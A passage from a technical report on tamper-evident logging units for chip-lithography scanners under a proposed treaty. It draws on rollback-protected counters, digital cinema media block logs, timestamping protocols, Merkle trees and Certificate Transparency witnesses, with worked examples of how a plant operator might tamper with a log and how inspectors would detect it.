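Both methods assume that whoever controls the storage wants to recover the newest record, but a scanner's operator may want to lose it. The operator could expose wafer 27, cut the power before the counter moves and delete the saved record, leaving the log and the counter in agreement at 26. The unit should therefore finish record 27 and raise the counter before the scanner exposes the wafer, using the interlock described earlier. At worst, a power cut would then leave a record for a wafer that the scanner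 never exposed, which a later record can correct.

Honest operators will sometimes need to restore a backup, for example after a disk failure. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) note in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that earlier defences treat every rollback as an attack and so rule out such restorations. Their system, Rebound, permits rollbacks authorised by a policy. For a scanner, the inspector could approve the restoration and the unit could log it. The counter would continue from its present value, so the lost records would still show as a gap.

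### Counters that other machines remember

Matetic and colleagues avoid wear by having a group of computers store each other's counters. When a protected program saves new data, it sends the new counter value to similar programs on other machines. After a restart, it retrieves the latest value from them. In a local network an update took only 1 to 2 milliseconds, and *CRISP* (2024) lists the number of updates as unlimited.

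Some members of the group may be compromised and others unreachable. To cope with *f* compromised and *u* unreachable members, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

members. Each update must reach *n* − *u* of them, and so must each later query. Any two sets of that size have at least *f* + 1 members in common, so at least one honest member that received the update will also answer the query. With one compromised and one unreachable member, the group needs four machines, and each update or query must reach three.

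Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can roll back the counter only by resetting every machine in the group. This is strong protection if the machines have different owners, but an operator with all four in his plant could reset them together. For a scanner, the inspector or other states should therefore hold some of the machines. The greater distance would lengthen delays, but a scanner that raises its counter once per lot could tolerate them.

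Nimble also relies on a group of endorsers, small programs that each run in a TEE and hold the log head in working memory. An endorser signs the log head together with the reader's nonce and has no command for returning to an earlier head. A reader accepts an answer only if a majority of the endorsers have signed it. The full log is kept in ordinary cloud storage. Angel and colleagues measured under 3.2 milliseconds per request with storage in fast memory, and about 30 milliseconds for updates with Microsoft's cloud database. When new endorsers take over, the old ones sign their final state along with the new endorsers' public keys, then erase their own signing keys. The handover between logging units proposed earlier could also include this erasure, so that a retired unit no longer holds a working key.

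Angel and colleagues say that current TEEs from Intel, AMD and Amazon cannot protect against someone with physical access. Endorsers in the operator's plant would therefore add little protection. Endorsers elsewhere would need a working connection to the scanner, and whenever it failed, the scanner would have to stop production or rely on its local counter. Combining a local chip with endorsers abroad seems better, because an operator would have to defeat both to hide a rollback for long.

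### What is available now

New logging units should not rely on Intel's monotonic counters. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, last reviewed in 2021, says the company had removed them from all Linux platforms but still supported them on Windows 10. In a reply to Jangid__Mohit_Kumar on Intel's support forum, an Intel employee wrote that the company had dropped them everywhere. It did so because most SGX customers use servers, which generally lack the controller that the counters needed. Rollback remains a concern, and *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) lists it among the known attacks.

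Intel's article suggests using a TPM instead. Another option is the replay-protected memory in eMMC chips, a common type of flash storage that has included a secure counter since version 4.4 of its standard. *CRISP* uses this memory in a small off-the-shelf computer, partly because its designers considered group systems such as ROTE too complex for wide use. A unit with either kind of chip can still be attacked. Physical attacks have extracted keys from some protected processors, and a thief with the signing key can sign any counter value.

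Banks and certificate authorities keep their keys in hardware security modules, which are more expensive devices with stronger casings. Some also have counters, but a buyer should check who can change them. Thales' *Monotonic Counter Objects* describes a 160-bit counter that rises by one each time a program reads it, but the device's security officer can set it to a different value. A bank's security officer is a trusted employee, but in a chip plant the officer would work for the operator, so the inspector would have to hold that role or choose a device without it.

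## Digital cinema projectors: a signed log and a protected clock inside the customer's machine

Film studios already require cinemas to use a sealed component, the media block, which decrypts each film and keeps a signed log of the showings. A cinema usually pays the distributor a share of its ticket sales, so it gains from any showing it doesn't report, and a dishonest projectionist could sell a copy of the film. The cinema owns the block and can read the log, but the only thing it can change is the clock, by a few minutes a year.

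DCI, a consortium of Hollywood studios, publishes the rules in its *Digital Cinema System Specification*. It released version 1.3 in 2018 and has revised it several times since. Cinepedia, an online reference on digital cinema, counts about 150,000 screens worldwide, few enough for the studios to run a closed system in which they trust the equipment manufacturers but not the cinemas. The parties to an agreement on scanners would similarly have to trust whoever built the logging units.

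### The sealed block and its projector

A film reaches the cinema encrypted. The studio separately sends a key message that only one particular media block can read. The message contains the film's decryption keys, the dates between which the block may use them, and a list of the other devices the studio trusts to handle the picture.

According to Cinepedia's *Media Block*, the block must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and must erase its keys if it is physically tampered with. Qube Cinema (2012) describes a commercial model with its circuits embedded in a hard, opaque material. This model generates its signing key internally and monitors its casing continuously. If it detects an intrusion, it erases the keys but keeps the log, so a cinema that breaks the block open can no longer use it to show films, and the evidence remains.

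The block also monitors its connection to the projector. When the two share a housing, an installer checks the projector for tampering and then "marries" it to the block. A battery-backed circuit monitors the connection from then on. If anyone breaks the connection, the block logs the event and stops decrypting films until an installer repeats the procedure. The same arrangement would make it much harder to unplug a scanner's logging unit for ten minutes. In a chip plant, however, the inspector should supervise the marriage, rather than someone who answers to the plant, as the supervisor in a cinema answers to the cinema.

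DCI requires the block to record events defined in SMPTE's *D-Cinema Operations* (2023), a standard from the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers. Most have an obvious counterpart in a scanner:

| Event in a cinema | Counterpart in a scanner |
|---|---|
| A run of frames plays, with the first and last frame and the key message used | Exposure record |
| A film starts, ends, or plays through without interruption | Start or end of a lot |
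| The block receives or deletes a film's keys | None |
| Someone opens or closes the projector's casing | Service access to the scanner |
| Someone joins or separates block and projector | Connection or disconnection of the logging unit |
| The block starts up, shuts down, changes its clock or receives new software | The same events in the logging unit |

The log also records failed attempts, such as trying to play a film after its key has expired. Many records name the person who authorised the event, but DCI concedes that the names are only as reliable as the cinema's control over who uses the equipment.

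### Headers, bodies and signed reports

SMPTE (2008) defines the format of the records, which is also an international standard, ISO's *Digital cinema (D-cinema) operations* (2009). Each record has a header and a body. The body, *B*ⱼ, holds the details of the event. The header, *H*ⱼ, holds general information and two hashes:

*H*ⱼ = (number, time, device, event type, hash(*H*ⱼ₋₁), hash(*B*ⱼ)).

The first hash links the header to the one before it, and the second fixes the contents of the body. When someone requests a report, the block puts the records in this form and protects the whole sequence with one signature on the hash of the last header.

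Suppose a scanner's logging unit issued a report on records 26, 27 and 28 in this format. The inspector would check the signature on header 28, then use header 28 to check header 27, and header 27 to check header 26. Deleting record 27 would break the link in header 28. Deleting record 28 would remove the signature, and deleting record 26 would leave a first header that still refers to an earlier one. But the operator could remove the *body* of record 27 without breaking the chain, because the chain links only the headers.

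The format protects each sequence but does not link one report to the next. The first header in a sequence has no predecessor, and the device may start the numbering at any number. A cinema with separate reports for January, February and March could hand over only those for January and March, and both would verify. DCI requires a permanent counter inside the block, but the 2008 format does not require the numbers in a report to come from it. A studio that notices the missing month can ask for February again while the block still has the data. To avoid the problem, a scanner log should use permanent numbers and start each report with the hash of the previous report's last header.

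The media block must have room for at least 12 months of typical log data. Nobody in the cinema can delete records, but when the memory is full, the block overwrites the oldest ones. In a scanner, the same design would let an operator push out old records by generating a flood of trivial events, for instance by restarting the unit repeatedly. DCI has a better rule for the smaller devices that report to the media block. Those devices may not overwrite a record until the block has collected it. A scanner's logging unit could likewise keep every record until the inspector confirmed receipt, since even a year of records would take little space.

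### When the log stops working

A cinema may not keep showing encrypted films when its signing device fails, whereas a German shop may keep selling. The block must refuse to start a film if it has not collected the records from the devices connected to it, or if there is any sign that it will be unable to log the showing. A device whose logging fails must stop working immediately, and the cinema must replace it. Only an authorised repair centre may clear the failed device's records, and only after recovering them.

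This gives the cinema a strong reason to keep the log working. The rule makes one exception for the sake of the audience. If the block loses contact with a separate security device during a film, the showing continues where possible. A scanner could similarly be allowed to finish the wafer it was working on, which would take at most 18 seconds in the running example.

The owner will think it disproportionate to stop such an expensive machine because a small component has failed. DCI's blocks can be replaced on site but not repaired there, which suggests a compromise. The plant could keep a sealed spare, already registered with the inspector, and swap it in within an hour or so, if the inspector could supervise at short notice, perhaps by video.

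### A clock that the cinema can move by six minutes

The media block has its own clock because a cinema that could change the time could get around the dates in the key message. By turning the clock back a week, it could keep showing a film after its licence had ended.

The manufacturer sets the clock to within one second of Coordinated Universal Time. After that, nobody may reset it, but the cinema may adjust it by up to six minutes in either direction in a calendar year to keep its auditoriums synchronised. Staff don't need special equipment to do this. The *SX-3000 Standalone Integrated Media Block User Manual* (2013), for example, shows the clock offset and the log under the same menu. The media block records each change, including its size in seconds and who authorised it. An attempt to exceed the limit fails, and the block can log the attempt.

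The clock may drift by up to 30 seconds a month, or six minutes a year, so the allowance is just enough to correct the worst permitted drift. A battery keeps the clock running when the power is off. It must last at least five years, and changing it must not interrupt the clock. If the battery ran out, a six-minute correction would be too small to restore the time, so the block would presumably have to go back to the manufacturer. A scanner's logging unit that loses the time should likewise stop until an inspector replaces it.

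With the slow time server described earlier, an operator could backdate about 2,900 exposure records after a month. A clock that met DCI's standard would be at most 30 seconds behind by then, enough to backdate one or two records. Heating or chilling the unit could increase a quartz clock's drift, but probably by no more than a minute or two a month.

The adjustment itself is the easier thing to abuse. Suppose the example scanner has such a clock and the operator turns it back by the full six minutes just after record 28:

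| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Record 27 | 00:07:48 | 00:07:48 |
| Record 28 | 00:08:06 | 00:08:06 |
| Clock moved by −360 seconds | 00:08:20 | 00:02:20 |
| Record 29 | 00:08:24 | 00:02:24 |
| Record 48 | 00:14:06 | 00:08:06 |
| Record 49 | 00:14:24 | 00:08:24 |

Records 29 to 48 now carry the same times as records 9 to 28. An inspector who sorted the log by time would mix the two groups. Sorting by record number restores the true order, and adding 360 seconds to each time recorded after the adjustment restores the true times.

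The operator could also use the adjustment to cover a gap. He disconnects the unit after record 28, exposes 20 wafers in six minutes, turns the clock back by six minutes and reconnects the unit. The next wafer's record is number 29 and carries the time 00:08:24, 18 seconds after record 28, so the times alone show no interruption. The adjustment record reveals the gap, as would the running total of fields proposed earlier. Even undetected, this method would hide only 20 wafers a year.

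Comparisons between machines are less certain. If scanner A's clock is six minutes fast and scanner B's is six minutes slow, a wafer that leaves A at 10:00 and starts on B at 10:10 will be logged as leaving A at 10:06 and starting on B at 10:04. The inspector can subtract any adjustments the operator made to the clocks, but the logs don't record drift. After a year without a check, drift can therefore leave the inspector unsure of the order of two events on different machines less than 12 minutes apart. Reading both clocks at every visit or using outside timestamps would reduce the uncertainty.

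The same margin applies to a legal deadline. If a production limit took effect a year after the last clock check, a clock with the worst permitted drift would be six minutes slow, and the operator could backdate 20 wafers. If the operator also set the clock back by the permitted six minutes, the total would rise to 40, but the inspector could see the second 20.

DCI's allowance for adjusting the clock renews each January, which is too loose for a treaty. An operator could turn the clock back six minutes on 31 December and six more the next day, or an hour over ten years. A scanner's clock should have a limit on its total deviation that only the inspector could reset.

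### Showing the headers and withholding the bodies

The same projector plays films from several studios, and no studio wants its rivals to see the log's details about its films. DCI requires that each studio be able to check independently that the log is intact. A cinema can give a studio the headers of all the records but only the bodies that concern that studio's films. The headers prove the number and order of all the records, including those whose bodies were left out.

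Chip plants are at least as secretive about their customers and their recipes, the machine settings for each layer. A scanner log could divide the information like this:

| Header, always visible | Body, normally withheld |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | Lot and wafer |
| Number of fields, and running total | Reticle |
| Logging unit's identity | Exposure settings |
| Hash of the previous header | Errors and repeated exposures |
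| Hash of the body | A random number |

In a scanner log, the reticle identifier has to move out of the header. A cinema log's header contains an identifier for the film, and anyone who knew the plant's numbering could use the scanner's equivalent to learn which design it was printing.

The random number is necessary because a hash does not hide contents that a reader can guess. Suppose the only unknowns in a body are which of 1,000 reticles, 50 customers and 200 exposure settings were used. An ordinary computer could hash all 10 million combinations within seconds and see which one matched. A 256-bit random number, generated by the logging unit and stored in the body, prevents this. Cinema playback records are harder to guess even without a random number, because each includes a long identifier for the key message.

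Even if the operator withheld every record body, the headers would show the inspector how much the scanner had produced each day and when it was idle. Some operators would regard that as a trade secret too, but an inspector can't verify production without learning something about it.

The withheld bodies could still conceal whether record 26 was for a permitted memory chip or a prohibited AI chip. If the operator said the 800 surplus passes in the earlier example were repeats on wafers that had come out badly, the wafer numbers needed to check this would also be in the withheld bodies.

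In the cinema format, withholding a body can also hide signs of tampering. The header gives only the broad type of event, such as "Operations", while the body records whether someone opened the casing, installed new software or changed the clock, and by how many seconds. Without the body of the clock-change record, the inspector could not undo the six-minute adjustment to the timestamps of record 29 and later records. An operator should therefore be allowed to withhold only the bodies of exposure records.

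Random checks would limit what the operator could hide in the exposure bodies. The inspector would pick record numbers at random, and the operator would have to produce those bodies, perhaps only to a neutral expert. The hashes in the headers would stop the operator substituting false ones, and a "lost" body should count as a refusal. If 12,000 of a month's 144,000 records belonged to secret wafers, or one in 12, a random sample of 50 would miss them all with probability (11/12)⁵⁰, or about 1.3 per cent. The same sample would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a single secret lot of 25 wafers. The inspector must also be able to recognise a suspect body, for example because its reticle is not on the declared list.

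### Laboratory tests and ageing cryptography

DCI publishes both the specification and a test plan for the equipment. Laboratory tests can show that a model refuses an excessive clock change or stops when its log fails. They don't show what cinemas have done to the devices since installation, which is what an inspector would most want to know.

Some of the cryptography in the cinema standards is now outdated. From 2016, American federal standards no longer allowed a random number generator that the cinema standards had used to derive some keys, and DCI had to replace the method. The 2023 log standard still links records with SHA-1, an old hash function, although its signatures use the stronger SHA-256. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker using their method must prepare both versions in advance, and a cinema controls little of what goes into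 a record. A scanner's operator chooses lot names and recipe text, and so has more room to prepare a matching pair. A new scanner log should use SHA-256 throughout and allow a change of algorithm later, because a scanner may stay in service for decades.

### A film needs a key and a wafer does not

The cinema log is probably close to complete for encrypted films, mainly because the media block that decrypts the film also logs the showing. A cinema that bypasses the block to avoid the log can't play the film. The studios also have continuing leverage, because every new film needs a new key message, and a studio that distrusts a device can leave it off the list.

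Unencrypted material has much weaker protection. The media block can play it without a key message, never creates a frame-playback record for it and adds no hidden mark to the picture. A cinema could also play it on equipment with no media block. Every wafer exposure on a scanner is like playing unencrypted material, because the operator already has the reticles, the resist and the wafers, and none of them has to pass through the logging unit.

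An agreement could add a scanner lock that needs regular permission from the inspector, much as Aarne and Petrie suggest for machines that make security processors. This would be weaker than a film key, because an operator who removed the lock would have a working scanner, while a cinema that defeats its media block still lacks the key.

The hidden mark is a further check on cinemas. During playback the block adds a pattern to the picture and sound that viewers should not notice but should survive re-recording. The pattern encodes 35 bits, of which 19 identify the device and 16 give the date and time to the nearest quarter of an hour. It repeats in every five minutes of film, though investigators may need up to half an hour of a pirate copy to read it. If the mark gives a time for which the log records no showing, the log is incomplete. A scanner can't easily add such a mark, because the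 pattern it prints is fixed on the reticle. A chip found on the black market might reveal which plant made it, but probably not which scanner exposed it or on what day.

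## Published digests: from newspaper timestamps to Certificate Transparency

A cinema's media block keeps accurate time even though its owner may want to change the clock, but the owner still holds the only copy of the log. If the logging unit sends its log heads to an outsider, such as the log notary described earlier, an operator can no longer change earlier records undetected. Those records must also have existed by the time the outsider received the head, whatever the operator's clock showed.

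### Dating a document without trusting a timekeeper

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins by contrasting digital files, which can be changed without a trace, with laboratory notebooks. An inventor writes on sewn, numbered pages, leaves none blank and has a notary stamp them, so later changes leave traces.

One remedy is a service that stores a dated copy of every document, but the service would see its clients' secrets and might lose the copies. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, the client sends only a hash. The service returns a signed certificate containing the hash and the time, and stores nothing. A dishonest service could still sign a false date for a favoured client.

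To prevent this, they link the certificates. The *n*th certificate is

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *ID*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ),

where *t*ₙ is the time, *ID*ₙ the client, *y*ₙ the client's hash, and *L*ₙ the link to the previous request:

*L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *ID*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, hash(*L*ₙ₋₁)).

When the next request arrives, the service tells the previous client who made it. If a scanner operator and the service conspire on Friday to date a log head to Monday, none of the certificates that other clients already hold from Monday will link to the false entry. A sceptic can check this by asking the next client for his certificate. The service can't date the head to next Monday either, because the certificate would have to include requests that have not yet arrived.

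The conspirators could still invent a chain of certificates, with accomplices posing as clients, that is longer than any sceptic would bother to follow. In a second scheme, the hash determines which *k* clients must sign and date it. If half of all clients are dishonest and *k* is 40, a forger must try about a trillion hashes to find one that selects only accomplices. A treaty with a handful of governments has too few signers for this kind of random selection, but all of them could sign instead.

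Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested combining a day's hashes into one and printing it in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter every copy. The company Surety has used the idea since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the then-current hash circled in the *New York Times*.

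A scanner operator would need to publish only the log head. One head a day would cover 4,800 records, but the operator could still rewrite them until the head was published.

### Timestamps on request

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard way to get a timestamp at any moment, usually known as RFC 3161. A logging unit that had just signed record 28 could use it as follows:

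1. The unit sends the timestamp authority its log head, the name of the hash function and a nonce.
2. The authority checks that it knows the hash function and that the head has the right length. It never sees the records.
3. The authority signs a token containing the head, the nonce, a unique serial number and the time. It may add how accurate the time is.
4. The unit checks the signature, the head, the nonce and whether the authority's certificate is still valid.
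5. The unit stores the token in the log.

If the token gives the time as 00:08:30 with an accuracy of one second, the authority made it between 00:08:29 and 00:08:31. Unless the authority guarantees that its times are always in order, two such tokens prove which head came first only if their times differ by more than two seconds, the sum of the two margins.

These tokens have serial numbers but no links to one another, so a dishonest authority can backdate one without contradicting the rest. A thief who has the authority's key can do the same, and Adams and colleagues warn that after a theft nobody can trust any token signed with that key. One remedy they suggest is to get tokens from two authorities. A scanner could use authorities in two rival states, which are unlikely to agree on a false date.

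### Catching a time server that reports the wrong time

The logging unit also needs to know the time itself, and an ordinary time server can mislead it without leaving any proof. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, describe a protocol that produces such proof. A device queries at least three servers, run by different organisations, one after another. Each signs a reply with the time and a radius, the margin within which it guarantees that the true time lies. The first request contains a random nonce. For every later one, the device hashes the previous reply together with a new random number:

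nonceⱼ₊₁ = hash(replyⱼ, randomⱼ₊₁).

The second server's reply depends on this nonce, so it must have come after the first server's reply. Call the time in a reply *m* and its radius *r*. If reply *i* came before reply *j*, honest servers always satisfy

*m*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ ≤ *m*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ.

Suppose all the servers give a radius of three seconds and server B is an hour slow:

| Query | Server | Time in the reply | Earliest true time | Latest true time |
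|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12:00:00 | 11:59:57 | 12:00:03 |
| 2 | B | 11:00:01 | 10:59:58 | 11:00:04 |
| 3 | C | 12:00:02 | 11:59:59 | 12:00:05 |

B replied after A, yet its latest possible time is almost an hour before A's earliest. Anyone who receives the recorded replies can verify that at least one server signed a wrong time, and C's reply suggests that it was B. If B had replied first, its early time would have caused no contradiction. The device queries the servers twice in the same order so that B also replies after the others.

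A logging unit could use Roughtime to detect a plant time server that runs slow. The operator can't forge the replies, but he could delay one on the plant's network so that the unit mistakes an old time for the current one. Under the protocol, the unit rejects replies that take too long, so its own clock needs to be reliable for only a few seconds. The IESG, the steering group of the body that sets internet standards, approved Roughtime as an experimental standard in March 2026.

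The unit could also use its log head when generating the random number. Each server's reply would then timestamp the log, and other servers' replies could contradict it.

### An earliest and a latest time

Bayer and colleagues state the general rule that proving a document was made after a given moment requires it to contain something that could not have been predicted before then. To prove that it was made before a given moment, someone must use it to cause an event that others observe.

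For a scanner log, suppose an unpredictable number becomes public at time *a* and the unit writes it into record *i*. Outsiders receive the log head for record *m* at time *b*. The unit can't have signed record *i* before *a*, because nobody knew the number. Every later record depends on record *i* through the hash chain, so it also came after *a*. The head depends on every record up to *m*, so all of those came before *b*. Therefore

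*a* ≤ time of signing record *k* ≤ *b*, for every *k* from *i* to *m*.

Suppose a public randomness service releases a number at 00:07:00, the unit includes it in record 25, and the head for record 28 appears in public at 00:15:00:

| Record | Time in the record | Signed no earlier than | Signed no later than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 00:06:54 | No bound | 00:15:00 |
| 25 | 00:07:12 | 00:07:00 | 00:15:00 |
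| 28 | 00:08:06 | 00:07:00 | 00:15:00 |
| 29 | 00:08:24 | 00:07:00 | No bound until the next head appears |

The eight-minute window for records 25 to 28 holds even if the unit's clock is wrong. If the operator delays the random number on its way to the unit, the window gets wider but stays correct.

Publishing the log head also defeats the slow clock described earlier. If outsiders receive the head when a production limit takes effect, the inspector can treat every record the head doesn't cover as made after the limit, whatever the record's date.

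But both bounds apply to when the record was signed, not to when the wafer was exposed. An operator who controls the signal that reaches the unit could have it sign record 26 at 00:07:30, then disconnect the unit and expose the wafer a week later. On the day before a limit begins, the operator of an idle scanner could have the unit sign 4,800 records for wafers to be printed afterwards, and the bounds on those records would still be correct.

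Haber and Stornetta noticed a similar gap between writing a document and stamping it. They suggested making the stamp part of the event where possible, as in a telephone exchange that could not connect a call without linking information from the previous one. The interlock proposed earlier could do this for a scanner by blocking each wafer's exposure until it receives the hash of that wafer's signed record. The signing and exposure times would then be close together, as long as nobody had altered the scanner's controls.

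### Proving that one record is in the log

Suppose an inspector has the log head from the end of the year and wants to check record 26. With a hash chain, the inspector must recompute every later link. Even if the operator sends only one 32-byte hash for each of the 1.75 million records, the hashes total 56 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Each record's hash is a leaf, and neighbouring hashes are hashed together in pairs, level by level, until only one, the root, is left. The root replaces the log head.

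In the four-leaf tree below, a record's toy hash is its number plus its field count. A pair's toy hash is the last three digits of 9 times the left value plus the right value.

```
                     530
                 /         \
             251             271
            /   \           /   \
         125     126     127     128
          |       |       |       |
       rec. 25 rec. 26 rec. 27 rec. 28
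```

To prove that record 26 is in the log, the operator supplies the record and two values: 125, its neighbour, and 271, the value for the other half of the tree. The inspector, who already has the root 530, calculates:

1. 26 + 100 = 126.
2. 9 × 125 + 126 = 1,251, which gives 251.
3. 9 × 251 + 271 = 2,530, which gives 530.

If the operator changes the record to 50 fields, the three steps give 76, 201 and 080, and the last doesn't match. The two supplied values are called an inclusion proof. Each additional hash in a proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof for a tree with a year's 1.75 million records needs 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. With twenty years of records, it would need 26 hashes.

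A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the inspector received the root when the tree had only records 25, 26 and 27. That root combined 251 and 127: 9 × 251 + 127 = 2,386, which gives 386. The operator later supplies 251, 127 and 128. The inspector first confirms that 251 and 127 still give 386, then combines 127 with 128 to get 271, and 251 with 271 to get 530, the new root. Both roots use the same 251 and 127, so the first three records have not changed.

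Maniatis and Baker, in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, achieve similarly short proofs by giving a hash chain extra links that jump back two, four, eight or more records. They prove that a log's keeper can't authenticate two different records for the same position against one published digest. The keeper can still authenticate different records to different readers by giving them different digests.

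Bayer and colleagues expected organisations to combine chains and trees. A company would chain its own records and send the newest hash to a shared service that builds a tree. This arrangement would also suit a scanner.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the largest working example of published hash trees, protects web browsing. A browser accepts a website's certificate if a recognised certificate authority has signed it, but a careless or dishonest authority could give an impostor a certificate for somebody else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs run by companies such as Google, Cloudflare and DigiCert, so website owners can look for certificates they did not request.

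Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, describes each log as a binary tree with the certificates as its leaves. The log regularly signs the tree's root and number of entries, producing a signed tree head. Independent programs called monitors download the entries and check that they produce the signed root. Many logs issue a promise to include a certificate and add it to the tree later, within a fixed delay. A newer design, proposed by Filippo Valsorda in 2023, removes the delay.

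Google Chrome also checks the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time tests of whether logs are available, include the entries they should and keep their trees consistent. Chrome's engineers aim to respond to an incident within 24 hours, and may eventually stop trusting the affected log.

Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, describes on agwa.name how a log called Yeti 2022 failed. On 30 June 2021 Cert Spotter computed the root of the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and the result did not match the signed tree head. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The log's operator then found that one bit had changed before the log signed its head. The log could not recover, because its operator would have had to find a certificate that matched the damaged hash.

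Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. In six cases, a log never included a certificate it had promised to include. In four, a log signed inconsistent tree heads. Most failures came from how logs merged or stored entries; two came from cosmic rays and one from a security breach. In July 2025, Ayer found that parts of the tree were missing from a new Cloudflare log. Cloudflare withdrew its request for Chrome to accept the logs in that series, as Valenta announced in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (2025).

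This record is good evidence that outsiders who recompute roots find mistakes. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a liar, since the causes Ayer lists don't include a deliberate split view.

A scanner log could also fail by accident, and a single wrong bit would look like tampering. The logging unit should therefore recompute the root from its stored records before signing it. If the unit still signs a bad root, the inspector can flip each of the 256 bits in the correct hash of the suspect record, one at a time, and check whether any result produces the signed root. A deliberate edit to the record would change about half the bits in its hash, so a match would point to an accident.

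### Witnesses and split views

Cert Spotter could not have caught a log that served Ayer one consistent tree and someone else a different one. Kong, Damon and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTng* that Certificate Transparency is still open to this attack. According to the design document for Sigsum, a public log of signed checksums, an attacker who controls a log would try this only if nobody was likely to notice.

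In the toy tree, a dishonest operator might give one country the root 530 and another the root 080, computed from a version in which record 26 has only 50 fields. Both roots cover four records, so if the countries compare the signed roots, the mismatch proves a split view. If the roots cover different numbers of records, the countries can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot supply.

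A *witness* makes this comparison routine. It stores the last root it saw from a log and requires a consistency proof for each new one before adding its own signature, called a cosignature. If readers accept a root only when at least *k* of the log's *n* witnesses have cosigned it, any two accepted roots have at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses in common. A split view can succeed only if all of these shared witnesses are dishonest. With ten witnesses and a threshold of three, two separate groups could cosign conflicting roots without any witness cheating.

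Public witnessing was still at an early stage in 2026. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes the ArmoredWitness network, which can serve many kinds of log. Google's TrustFabric team operated the whole network and called for more independent operators. In spring 2026 transparency.dev listed the team's test witnesses and said that a production version was in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test witness from a second organisation and warns users to expect bugs.

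Chrome plans to make a similar check compulsory for a new type of certificate. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) describes these certificates, which have public logging built in. According to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026), a standalone certificate of this type will need at least two cosignatures, one from the certificate authority and one from a mirror, a server that keeps a copy of the log. Chrome plans to start production use in 2027.

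### Rival governments as witnesses for a fleet of scanners

Nobody seems to have proposed witnesses for scanner logs, but rival governments would suit the role because they have little reason to help one another cheat. Suppose five governments witness the log of every registered scanner. The number of cosignatures required determines both how hard it is to present a split view and how easily governments can obstruct an honest operator:

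| Cosignatures required | Dishonest governments needed for a split view | Governments needed to block a root |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Three cosignatures are too few, because the operator's own government might be the dishonest one. Four seems best. Two hostile governments could still refuse to sign, but the other three would hold the root and could confirm that the operator submitted it on time.

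Witnesses would also limit rollback. If the governments hold a root that covers record 50, an operator who restores the logging unit to record 25 can't prove that the new log is consistent with the old one. With a root every 15 minutes, the operator could still hide up to 50 wafers by restoring a copy before the next root was due, and the unit's own counter would have to reveal that.

The governments could combine the scanners' roots into one fleet-wide tree. Bayer and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which regional winners meet in a final, and note that anyone can calculate the result without a central organiser. For the 314 EUV machines that ASML counts as operating, the tree would add nine hashes to a proof. An inspector could therefore link any record from a machine's year to the fleet-wide root with 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A newspaper would need to print only 64 characters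 a day. Each registered scanner should have a fixed place in the tree, so that one that fails to report leaves a visible gap.

### What published roots would reveal

Certificate logs publish their size with every signed tree head. Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log* shows that log's entry count, 1,499,609,044, and its hourly growth. If a scanner's roots also included the log's size, and the log grew from 100,000 to 100,200 wafer records between nine and ten o'clock, every witness would know that the plant had exposed 200 wafers. Competitors could follow the plant's output hour by hour, and a rival government could see when a sensitive production run began.

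The inspector needs these figures, but the witnesses do not. *Agent Flight Recorder* offers a way to hide them. *Agent Flight Recorder* divides a log into periods, builds a separate tree for each, and publishes only a chained root,

*R*ₜ = hash(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *M*ₜ is the root of the period's own tree. A scanner could publish *R*ₜ every hour and include a random number in each hourly tree, so that nobody could guess its contents. Each root would be 32 bytes long whether the scanner had exposed 200 wafers or none. A witness would need only *M*ₜ and the previous root to check the chain, and would refuse to sign two roots for the same hour.

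Each period should last a fixed time so that publication times don't reveal the scanner's throughput. *Agent Flight Recorder* ends a period after a fixed number of events. With 100 wafers per period, the example scanner would publish every half hour at full speed and every hour at half speed. The length of an inclusion proof also reveals roughly how many records a tree holds. The unit can hide this number by filling every hourly tree with dummy entries up to 256 leaves, which is enough for the 200 exposure records, 16 lot records and four heartbeats of an hour at full speed.

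*Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its roots on a public blockchain, which serves the same purpose as the newspaper. It estimates a cost of $2.30 per 1,000 roots, so publishing one scanner's roots hourly would cost about $20 a year. It recommends a blockchain mainly for parties who have not already agreed on a neutral intermediary. Governments that sign a treaty can agree on their witnesses in advance, so they would need a blockchain only to guard against collusion among themselves.

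### Linking the machines to one another

Scanners could also witness each other. Maniatis and Baker used their skip lists in Timeweave, a system in which each part of a network keeps its own trustworthy view of a shared log. Similarly, each logging unit could write the latest roots from several other scanners into its heartbeat records.

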